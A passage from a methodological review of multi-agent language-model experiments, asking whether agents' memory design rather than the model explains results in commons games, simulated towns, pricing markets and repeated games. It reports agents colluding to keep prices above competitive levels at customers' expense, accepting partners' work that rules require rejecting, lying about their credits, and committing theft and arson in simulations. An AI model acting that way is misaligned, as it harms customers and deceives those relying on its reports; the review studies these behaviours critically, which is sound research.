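Curvo and colleagues interpret the last result as stronger models influencing a weaker one through conversation. That seems right for the second month, but for the influence to last until the twelfth, the weaker agent also needs a record of what it agreed to or repeated reminders from the others. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of records and reminders.

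The 2026 variants changed more of the scaffold. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and changed only the instructions for how to reason before acting. With the worst instructions, the resource lasted about 16% of the twelve months on average, or about two months. With their own method, which has each agent work out a division of labour from its assigned role and the current scene, it lasted 85%, or about ten months, without the discussion that the original study found so important.

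Yuan and colleagues also ran something close to a memory ablation. When they withheld the record of what other agents had done in earlier rounds, average survival fell from 85.2% to 81.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with a loss of about ten points. The method they tested tells agents to read the present state of the resource and doesn't rely on past behaviour, so it's the design least likely to suffer from losing that record. They didn't report the same test for the methods that predict other agents' behaviour from their past actions, where losing the record would probably matter more.

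In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and record a memory of each round. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted the full game with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs without self-government and 75% with it, though the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, self-government hardly helped. Agents proposed laws to expel members but then voted those laws down.

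Rehm had eight models vote on a fixed ballot, outside the live game, on a minimal law that expels one named agent. Every model saw the same law and the same world, so differences in accumulated memory couldn't affect the vote. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about communal duty and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Rehm concludes that there is almost no stable disposition to discover.

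In a related test, Rehm found that models responded differently to the same text, which described a law whose expulsion would take effect only later. GPT-5.4 Nano usually mentioned the expulsion when explaining its vote and never voted for the law, while Claude Haiku 4.5 voted for the law every time it mentioned the expulsion. But a fixed ballot measures a single response rather than how a society develops, and Rehm acknowledges that a different memory design could change the live results, even with eight models and matched random seeds.

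### Emergence World's five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, with five towns of ten agents that ran for 15 days each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools, including tools for voting, publishing, hugging, punching, stealing and burning down buildings. They needed credits to restore their energy, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. A proposal at the town hall could change the rules if 70% voted for it.

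| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, extinct in about four days | 183 | No new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 in a count by agent | 15 new articles |

Crimes here are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The GPT-5-mini agents died by running out of energy. The only other way to die was to be voted out, and nobody in that town voted. Lying didn't count as a crime, which makes the Claude town look better than it otherwise would. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' pleas for help with their bank balances and found 18 cases in the Claude town of agents falsely claiming to have no credits, more than in any other town.

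Akkil and colleagues describe the model as the only thing that varied, and say that a high crime count under identical rules shows a tendency "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". In their limitations section, however, they ask readers to treat the results as illustrations, not as causal claims about models. They ran each town "several" times and found the general pattern consistent, but they don't say how many times, and the published figures come from one representative run per town.

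The model wasn't strictly the only variable. Each town used its vendor's default temperature and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and each agent's prompt named the model that powered it. These differences may be unimportant, but there was a larger one in the agents' memories.

### Who writes the memories

Akkil and colleagues describe three memory systems: an episodic record, a diary and a set of relationships. The prompt template in their appendix contains several more kinds of stored text.

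| Memory | Who writes it | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record of events, actions and dialogue | The software | The agent searches it |
| Diary | The agent | The agent chooses to read it |
| Relationships, such as rival or best friend | The agent chooses the label | The prompt lists them, with trust levels |
| Long-term memories and a "soul" of core beliefs | The agent | The prompt lists them |
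| Summaries of past experiences and conversations | An unidentified model | The prompt includes them |

Agents can also delete their memories or share them with a neighbour. A separate system agent writes a daily newspaper about the town. Akkil and colleagues removed none of these components.

Knowing which model writes the summaries would help. If each town's own model summarizes its agents' past, the towns differ in what information the summaries leave out as well as in how the agents act. If one model writes all the summaries, its tendencies affect every town, perhaps in different ways.

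All five towns started with the same memory code and empty memories, but they didn't keep the same memories for long. If $M_t$ is an agent's store at time $t$, $o_t$ what it observes and $a_t$ what it does, the store develops as

$$M_{t+1} = U_\theta(M_t, o_t, a_t)$$

The update $U$ has the subscript $\theta$, for the model, because the model chooses the relationship labels, the diary entries and the facts worth keeping. The observations also depend on the model, because in four of the towns every neighbour runs on it. By the second week, a Gemini agent is responding to a past full of arson and a Claude agent to one full of town-hall votes, so comparing their behaviour means comparing two models with different histories.

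How often a model records hostility could determine whether a feud dies out or grows. Suppose three agents see each punch, each agent records it as hostile with probability $w$, and half of those records eventually lead to another punch. Each punch then causes $3 \times w \times 0.5 = 1.5w$ more on average. Now take two models that are equally likely to act on a hostile record but differ in $w$. With $w = 0.3$, each punch causes 0.45 more, and a feud that starts with one punch averages fewer than two in total before it dies out. With $w = 0.9$, each punch causes 1.35 more, and the tenth round of retaliation averages about 20 punches.

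An observer would call the second town's model violent, even though both models respond to the same record in the same way. The difference still comes from the models, because each writes its own notes, but it would disappear if the software recorded every punch identically. A warning that the model is violent would therefore mislead a developer who used it with that kind of memory. The numbers are invented, but they suggest one reason why small differences between models might produce towns at opposite extremes, the pattern Akkil and colleagues report.

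### What the first day and the mixed town add

The start of each run is better evidence about the models, because the agents had hardly any memories yet. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, who hit back within the same minute. Within 90 minutes there had been a theft and more threats, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. Agents in the Claude town passed a dozen measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Stored grudges can't explain such an early difference, though the agents' prompts already included the most recent exchanges.

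Even so, the early difference arose in response to a rather odd prompt, which told agents that they could gain influence by punching and intimidating others, and also that violence was criminal. The Claude agents gave priority to the prohibition, and the Grok agents often didn't. Anchor, the agent who hit back in the Grok town, had a role description that called for physical confrontations and manufacturing conflict. The difference between the models is real, but it is narrower than the claim that Claude builds stable societies and Grok destroys them.

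The GPT-5-mini town probably didn't fail because its agents forgot their needs. Every prompt included the agent's energy level, a warning that the agent would die if it reached zero, and a note that the agent could earn credits by pitching for grants every few days.

Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed town had three Grok agents in three roles, while the Grok town had ten agents in all ten roles. They attribute the fall to a "low-violation majority" around the Grok agents, but elsewhere say the Claude agents in the same town were exposed to a "high-violation majority". In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations.

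Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, threatening a neighbour called Flora once and stealing from Flora twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home. Akkil and colleagues treat this as a change of norms. However, at the mixed-town rate, a stretch of 1,826 actions would contain no violations about a quarter of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a change.

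In the threat, Kade listed Flora's offences, including burning the home twice, the library twice and 27 buildings in all. Several components of the platform could have supplied this record. Rerunning the same days without the relationship list, or with the arson still on record but not attributed to Flora, would show whether Kade's revenge depended on that record. Extending the question to whole towns would require a crossed design.

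The AI Village, which the AI Digest project has run in public since 2025, is even less controlled. Agents from several companies share a group chat, use their own computers and work on goals such as raising money for charity, carrying notes from one session to the next. The models, goals and software have changed over time, and no parallel village runs the same models with a different memory. The village can reveal behaviour worth testing, but if one model seems diligent and another seems to give up easily, the difference could come from their notes.

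The table sets out what each design can support.

| Study | Main claim | Memory design | Memory ablated? | What the design can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Only the strongest models sustain a shared resource | Dated facts, the agent's own notes, reflection | No; they removed communication and added a hint | Models differ in this scaffold, and one added line can reverse the result |
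| Curvo and colleagues | The original results hold, and strong models can influence weak ones | GovSim's standard configuration | No | The fishery result is repeatable with that memory |
| Van Erven and colleagues | Scale matters, and reasoning models do better | GovSim framework | None reported | The claims about scale are repeatable, and hints help older models most |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reasoning from roles and the scene sustains the resource | Current state plus others' past actions | Partly; they withheld others' past actions | One model's result depends heavily on its instructions |
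| Rehm | The form of a choice decides which laws pass | A memory recorded each round | No, but fixed ballots hold the situation constant | Wording changes votes, and models differ on identical ballots |
| Akkil and colleagues | The model determines what kind of society develops | Event record, diary, relationships, summaries and core beliefs | No | Towns on different models diverged under one scaffold |
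| AI Village | No single controlled claim | Notes carried between sessions | No controlled test | Ideas for experiments |

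## Collusion among pricing agents that keep notes

Pricing agents usually have only a table of past sales and some notes to themselves, which is less memory than the agents in GovSim and Emergence World have. In the best-known pricing experiment, the researchers also tested the agents with their notes erased.

### The experiment

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 periods. In each period the agents set their prices at the same time, without communicating. Each agent's prompt told it to maximize long-run profit and stated its production cost. It also contained two records of the past:

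- The market history listed both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits.
- Two text files, PLANS and INSIGHTS, held what the model had written for itself in the previous period. New text overwrote the old, so an idea survived only if the model copied it forward.

Each unit cost 1 to produce. With prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sold

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

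units and earned $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. The agents didn't know this formula and had to learn from their sales.

At the competitive benchmark price, $p^N \approx 1.47$, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly benchmark price, $p^M \approx 1.93$, maximizes the sellers' combined profit. Each seller earns about 34 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 22 if both charge the competitive one. But a seller that charges 1.47 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns about 37 and leaves the rival with 12. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which their cooperation comes at the customers' expense.

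A common index puts prices on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they reminded agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged agents to explore and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, an index of about 0.48. The first prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum.

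In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first condition with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, which correspond to indices of about 0.70 and 0.55, so the result isn't unique to GPT-4.

Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, which they define broadly to include any high prices that learning algorithms reach without human design. The definition doesn't require an agreement or even an intention to coordinate.

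### The price-war explanation

Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices partly to the agents' expectation that a price cut would start a price war. Some of the evidence comes from the agents' notes. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and the prompt that led to higher prices produced more of them. But the plans contained over 88,000 sentences, so explicit mentions were rare.

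To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. They left the market history unchanged. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the next price was 0.038 lower.

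This is content replacement in a two-seller market, and it's the paper's best evidence that notes influence prices there. Erasing the insights can't explain the results, since the researchers erased them in both tests and prices moved in opposite directions. Prices differed by 0.077 between the two kinds of note, about a sixth of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But the tests measured only the next price, so they don't show how much of the high pricing over 300 periods came from notes.

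Other evidence for the price-war explanation is weaker. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, more strongly with the first prompt, and read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that cared only about its current profit would also respond to a rival's cut. Under the demand formula, such a seller would do best near the competitive price by cutting about 0.4 for each 1.0 it expects the rival to cut, which is more than the agents did.

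Another of their tests complicates the link between concern about price wars and higher prices. They changed the second prompt to say that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. The agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, yet the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685.

### Erasing the notes

Fish and colleagues ran 12 trials with GPT-4 in each of four conditions, erasing either, both or neither of the model's two note files between periods. The model still had to write both files every period, so it had the same opportunity to reason before choosing a price in all four conditions. A run counted as converged if the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prices in the last 100 periods were both within 5% of the monopoly price.

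| Converged runs | Insights kept | Insights erased |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans kept** | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Plans erased** | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Only six runs converged when both the insights and the plans were erased. Erasing only the insights didn't change the number of runs that converged, and erasing only the plans reduced it by one. If the two effects were additive, 11 runs would have converged without either file. A researcher who removed one file at a time would probably conclude, wrongly, that the notes don't matter.

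The likely reason is that each file can stand in for the other. Both hold free text, so the model can write a plan in the insights file. Removing one component at a time measures what that component adds when all the others are present, so it can miss components that substitute for each other. Removing them together as well fixes this.

With so few runs, chance is worth checking. Between the condition with both files and the condition with neither, six of 24 runs failed, all of them without notes. If the notes made no difference, the probability of all six landing there would be

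$$\binom{12}{6} \Big/ \binom{24}{6} = \frac{924}{134{,}596} \approx 0.007$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.014 (Fisher's exact test), which is fairly good evidence that the notes helped. Whether the insights file contributed separately is less certain. With the plans already erased, the drop from 11 runs to six has a p-value of about 0.07.

Fish and colleagues call the condition without either notes file "No Memory", but the agent could still read up to 100 periods of its own prices, sales and profits. The ablation therefore tested the effect of adding notes to this history, and half the runs converged with the history alone.

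More importantly, these runs had only one seller. A single seller has nobody to collude with, and the monopoly price maximizes its profit. The ablation therefore shows that notes help GPT-4 price competently, but it is not direct evidence about collusion. Fish and colleagues do not report the ablation with two sellers, and its result would be hard to predict. Without notes, agents might lose track of a plan to keep prices high, or they might fail to discover that undercutting is profitable.

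### Restarting from a saved history

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) removed memory from agents that were already colluding, although in a different kind of task. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange short messages about their findings and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the partner's complete log, but the log never fits into the messages, so the rules always require rejection. However, agents are rewarded for judging correctly whether the partner got its task right, so accepting usually earns a higher reward. An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept.

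Cahyono let pairs play with the reward until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved the full contents of their memories. He collected 15 such histories for each of three models and restarted each history under different treatments, usually for five more episodes. Including side experiments, he ran 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of collusive episodes after the reward stopped without notice.

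| Memory after the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Without private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Without the reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Without past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek showed a more extreme version of the pattern seen with the note files. Removing any one part of its memory changed almost nothing, but removing all of it ended the collusion. GPT-6-Luna, by contrast, depended on the past messages. An ablation on one model therefore may not show which part of memory matters for another.

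Telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 56% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 97% for Gemini and not at all for DeepSeek. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. It seems that the reward was needed to start collusion and that memory kept it going.

The shared starting point makes these comparisons persuasive. If Cahyono had instead given some pairs a complete memory and others a reduced one from the first episode, the pairs would have had different conversations by the time he compared them, and some with reduced memory might never have colluded. Comparing only the pairs that colluded would then mean comparing different kinds of pairs.

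Restarting avoids this. Let $Y_h(a)$ be the share of collusive episodes after history $h$ restarts under treatment $a$. The estimated effect of treatment $a$ compared with $b$ is the average, over $n$ histories, of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n}\big[Y_h(a) - Y_h(b)\big]$$

The two restarts in each pair share the same past and upcoming tasks, so neither the past nor the tasks can explain a systematic difference between them. One pair proves little because the models' replies are partly random, but a difference in a consistent direction across 15 histories is informative. For example, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in 13 of the 15 histories when it restarted without the reasons for past verdicts (p = 0.002).

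Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model. After the reward stopped, the agents that kept their memory still accepted unverified work in 73% of their verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini, while the new agents never did. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so calling that model collusive or honest would be wrong about one of them.

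Every history came from a pair that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, so the results concern what sustains collusion, not how memory affects its start. They may also overstate how persistent collusion is, since pairs that took longer to collude might give it up more easily. "Collusion" is a strong word for accepting a summary when the complete log can't be sent, and Cahyono himself calls this a reasonable adaptation. When he removed the message limit and planted faulty work, agents with a colluding past accepted that work in only two of 135 cases.

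He also tried the method on pricing, using Fish and colleagues' market and note files with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets settled into a range of high prices he had defined as collusive. When he restarted them with the same agents, both firms priced within that range in all 30 periods. With two fresh agents, both did so in only one of 30 periods.

The fresh agents left the range by charging more, so their leaving it does not prove that memory sustained the collusion. They opened near the price ceiling stated in their prompts, above the monopoly price. Cahyono discarded the test because fresh agents had no competitive behaviour to return to. If the only reported measure had been whether collusion continued, the ablation would have counted as a success even though customers were paying more.

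### Other pricing studies

Removing memory has a different effect on learning algorithms that start untrained. In *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), agents trained by trial and error chose the lowest possible price when they had no record of the past, and higher prices when they had one. A language model without a record still has habits from its training, which may explain why removing its memory doesn't make it price competitively.

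Several later studies kept the note files and changed other parts of the experiment. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the average price with the second prompt was slightly below the competitive level. The results also gave less support to the price-war explanation, because agents responded more strongly to a rival's price with the second prompt, which produced lower prices. Fish and colleagues had found the reverse.

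Garra then tested three ways of reducing prices, with seven runs per prompt in each condition. For the first prompt, the index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 when agents were warned that the market was monitored, and to 0.08 when a regulator deducted expected damages from their profits. Adding a third seller with random prices lowered the index to −0.37, measured against benchmarks recalculated for that market. Garra didn't vary memory, so it's unclear whether any of these remedies would work as well on agents with different notes.

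*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) also kept the note files but changed the model. It compared GPT-4o with two further-trained versions, one trained to pursue its own interest and the other, the "moral" version, to weigh what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With the first prompt, all three priced above the competitive level, GPT-4o the highest and the moral version the lowest. With the second, the moral version priced well below the competitive level. Training clearly changed the outcome under this memory design, but each version also wrote its own notes, as in Emergence World.

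*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) changed the agents' goals. When one of two sellers was told to maximize only its immediate profit, the other, more patient seller settled at a price of $1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of $1.80.

Memory designs also differ between studies. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), an early pricing experiment, agents revised their strategies only every 20 rounds, in a reflection phase that used condensed data from up to 400 rounds. Fish and colleagues' agents could rewrite their plans every period.

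In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of memory with two sellers. They rebuilt Fish and colleagues' agents with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced prices near the monopoly level, and then changed what the agents could see, with five runs per condition. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the index, as did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Shortening the raw history didn't lower prices.

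The summary was a software-calculated table of average sales and profits at each price the agent had tried. It mostly left out the order of events, which presumably made it harder to tell who cut prices first or whether a rival retaliated. Agents also discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes when they had the raw history and could see rival prices, but in at most 6% when they had the summary and rival prices were hidden. These discussions covered topics such as avoiding a price war.

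Bichler and colleagues caution that individual runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The effects also depend on the opponent. In a different market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, they paired one of the original agents with an agent that used summaries. The market price averaged 0.36 when the second agent could see its rival's prices and 0.26 when it couldn't, with one run of each. Even 0.26 is far above that market's competitive range, which ends at 0.126. The second agent could still infer from its own sales that high prices were working.

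In these tests, Bichler and colleagues merged the two note files into one but never removed the merged file. Together, the two studies erased the notes of a seller with no rival and altered the market history of competing sellers. Erasing the notes of two competing sellers and reporting the prices they then charge would directly test whether notes sustain collusion.

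## Experiments that alter the history agents can see

An experimenter can alter an agent's record of past play by changing its length (how many rounds it covers), its content (the events reported for those rounds), or its format (how the same events are presented, such as in a table instead of sentences). Bichler and colleagues changed all three at once when they replaced a price history with a table of averages, so their comparison can't show which of the three changes lowered prices.

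The length of the visible history is the hardest property to change alone, because agents with a longer window usually see different events too. Extending the window from two rounds to 80 might add one old defection or 70, depending on how the game has gone.

### Longer windows in four games

Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests. Seven open models played four games against copies of themselves, with history windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds and three runs per setting. Agents saw every player's moves in the visible rounds, were instructed to maximize their long-run total, and wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The prompt also gave the chance of another round as 99%. With that probability, games would have averaged about 100 rounds, but these seem to have run for 500.

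Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with three players. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 deducted from the other. A player therefore scores more by claiming one point less than the other player, and the two can undercut each other down to 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth game was a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time.

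The table gives the cooperation rate, in percent, with two rounds visible and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
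| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 model-game pairs as showing the "memory curse" and the other ten as immune. The size of the fall varies widely among the 18. GPT-OSS-120B lost 85 points in the trust game and Mistral lost three.

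In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the decline in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation occurred as the visible history grew from two rounds to five. The model cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible, 84.9% with three and 36.2% with five. That last drop followed the addition of only two lines of history, so a general difficulty with long prompts is unlikely to explain it. With 80 rounds visible, the rate was 20.6%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 15 percentage points.

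In the trust game, cooperation was also low when models saw no past rounds, with every model cooperating in less than 15% of its moves. Similarly, the students in Ma and colleagues' experiment cooperated less when they had no record of their partners. Most of the models whose cooperation declined did best with a window of one to five rounds.

The strict definition of cooperation in the traveler's dilemma complicates the headline count. Qwen's cooperation rate in that game fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 points to 3.97, which is about what two players get when both claim 4. The agents had mostly moved one step down from full cooperation.

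The other concerns the immune pairs. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever they had any history. Their records contained almost no defections, so a longer window only added more cooperation. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models forgive defections. Qwen's behavior in the public goods game is better evidence, because it kept contributing about 98% of the time even though its records included some free-riding.

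### Unequal memories in the same game

A pair of agents with 80-round memory windows soon has a different history of play from a pair with two-round windows. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds with an agent on the same model that saw 80, so that both kinds of agent had the same history.

| Trust game | Two-round agent | 80-round agent | Two agents with two rounds each |
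|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 32% | 4% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 18% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 13% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 5% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The agent with the longer memory cooperated less in all five cases. For every model except Mistral, the short-memory agent also cooperated less than it did with another short-memory agent. An agent's memory therefore affected its partner's behaviour as well as its own, so one agent's cooperation rate is hard to interpret when a study doesn't describe the other agent's memory.

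The paper calls the long-memory agents "grudge-holders", but the results also fit the explanation that they are exploiting their partners rather than punishing them. An agent that can see 80 rounds may notice that its partner keeps returning to cooperation after being betrayed, and in this game betraying a cooperator yields twice the payoff of cooperating with one. Pairing the agent with a script that defects once and then always cooperates would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if the researchers also read the agent's stated reasons. Swapping seats would also be a useful check, since the short-memory agent was always Player 1 and the paper describes the payoffs as dependent on role.

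Results were less consistent for groups of three in the public goods game. When long-memory agents replaced short-memory ones, cooperation for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 47% with no long-memory agents to 28% with one and 16% with two, which Liu and colleagues describe as contagious distrust. For Llama 4 Scout, the same replacements raised cooperation from 83% to 89% and then 90%, but it dropped to 46% when all three agents had long memories.

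Some of this may be chance. In the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 5.2% when all three players saw 80 rounds. In the mixed-group results, the same condition averaged 21.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.3. Three runs are too few when single runs can differ this much.

### Invented records of cooperation

To separate the effect of content from that of length, Liu and colleagues kept the visible record at 80 rounds but invented most of it. In the trust game, they replaced the 78 older rounds with ones in which both players cooperated and left the two latest rounds unchanged. This content replacement had a large effect.

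| Trust game | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real | Only 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |

The records in the first two columns are equally long, so length alone can't have caused the collapse. This is the study's strongest result, but it weakens as more of the real history is restored. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation was 71% with ten real rounds and 12% with 40.

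The last column, which comes from the main experiment, allows a comparison that the paper doesn't discuss. If the false records worked only by hiding old defections, they should have done about as well as a two-round window, which also hides them. They did better for all five models, and by more than 30 points for three of them, so the false records seem to have also given agents a positive reason to cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that the content of the history matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much harm the real record did.

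The invented rounds also changed both players' histories at once, showing 78 cooperative moves by the partner and 78 by the agent itself. An agent might cooperate because its partner looks trustworthy, or because it is continuing its own apparent habit. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so the second explanation is worth testing. Researchers could falsify only the partner's moves in one condition and only the agent's own moves in another.

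The experiment also does not show that length is harmless. Length might matter when a record is mixed, for example if agents give more weight to ten defections in 80 rounds than to one in eight. Testing that would require records of different lengths with the same share of defections in the same order.

A variant in the traveler's dilemma comes closer to showing how past defections affect cooperation. Liu and colleagues compared an invented history of full cooperation with one that mixed fully cooperative rounds and rounds in which both players made the lowest claim, in proportions based on actual play. With two real rounds left in place, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after the fully cooperative history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's rates were 52% and 29%.

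Gemma, however, cooperated 94% of the time after the mixed history, compared with 35% after its real one, so visible defections weren't enough to stop it from cooperating. The intermediate claims or the order of events in the real record may have mattered for Gemma, since the mixed history removed the claims and changed the order.

### Written reasoning and fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also intervened in how agents turn their record into a decision, by rerunning the experiment with an instruction to output only the move. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 model-game pairs, lower in four and the same in seven. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game, cooperation was 100% without reasoning and 7% with it.

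This supports the claim that reasoning often makes the decline worse, but the paper's summary of the test overstates the case by listing, for each model, only the game in which reasoning did the most damage. It leaves out, for example, that Gemma with 80 rounds visible contributed to the public good in 53% of its moves when it reasoned and in none when it didn't.

Removing the written reasoning didn't always prevent the decline either. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell by 71.5 points between the two-round and 80-round windows both with and without written reasoning, although without it most of the fall came at longer windows. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned even when instructed not to explain.

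The results for the three-round window are also odd. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of its trust-game moves at every window from one to 80 rounds except the three-round window, where it cooperated in 61%. Gemma contributed to the public good only at the three-round window, where it did so 79% of the time. Nothing in the games explains why three rounds would differ. Both values are close to what the models produced with reasoning (51% for Llama and 71% for Gemma), so some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on these runs.

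Liu and colleagues think that long records crowd out thinking about the future. Their first piece of evidence is that GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "mutual" 57% less with an 80-round window than with a two-round window, while words such as "betray" and "risk" became slightly less common. The agents were apparently talking less about cooperation without becoming more suspicious. But with the longer window they were mostly defecting, and reasoning about a game full of defections will contain less talk of trust whatever caused the defections.

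The researchers then tried to change the reasoning directly. They collected reasoning texts from the public goods game, selected 1,751 that contained a lot of language about the future, and used them to train a small set of added weights for Mistral 7B. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model's cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation also rose in three games it had not trained on: from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

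The transfer to new games is impressive, but it may not reflect a new style of thinking. Of the texts that passed the filter for forward-looking language, 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned only to cooperate. Its cooperation also rose when few past rounds were visible, from 38% to 92% in the trust game with two rounds visible, so the training did more than cancel the effect of a long record.

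This would be a better probe with a comparison model trained on texts that end in cooperation but contain little about the future, and with an opponent that defects. The defecting opponent would help because two copies of a model that always cooperates will fill their records with cooperation, and then the length of the window hardly matters.

### Memory with and without a personality

Other parts of the prompt can change the effect of memory too. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) uses the Social Particle Swarm, an existing simulation whose agents originally followed fixed rules. It places 100 agents on a plane where distance represents social closeness. At each of 500 steps, every agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with all neighbours within a certain distance and decides whether to cooperate next and where to move. Nearby partners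 count for more than distant ones. Agents can therefore move away from a defector, which they can't do in a two-player game.

The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each saw its most recent encounters with each neighbour, with the memory length set to zero, one, two or three encounters. Even at zero, the prompt included the neighbours' current moves and the agent's total score, so these agents knew more than the students in Ma and colleagues' study did without a record.

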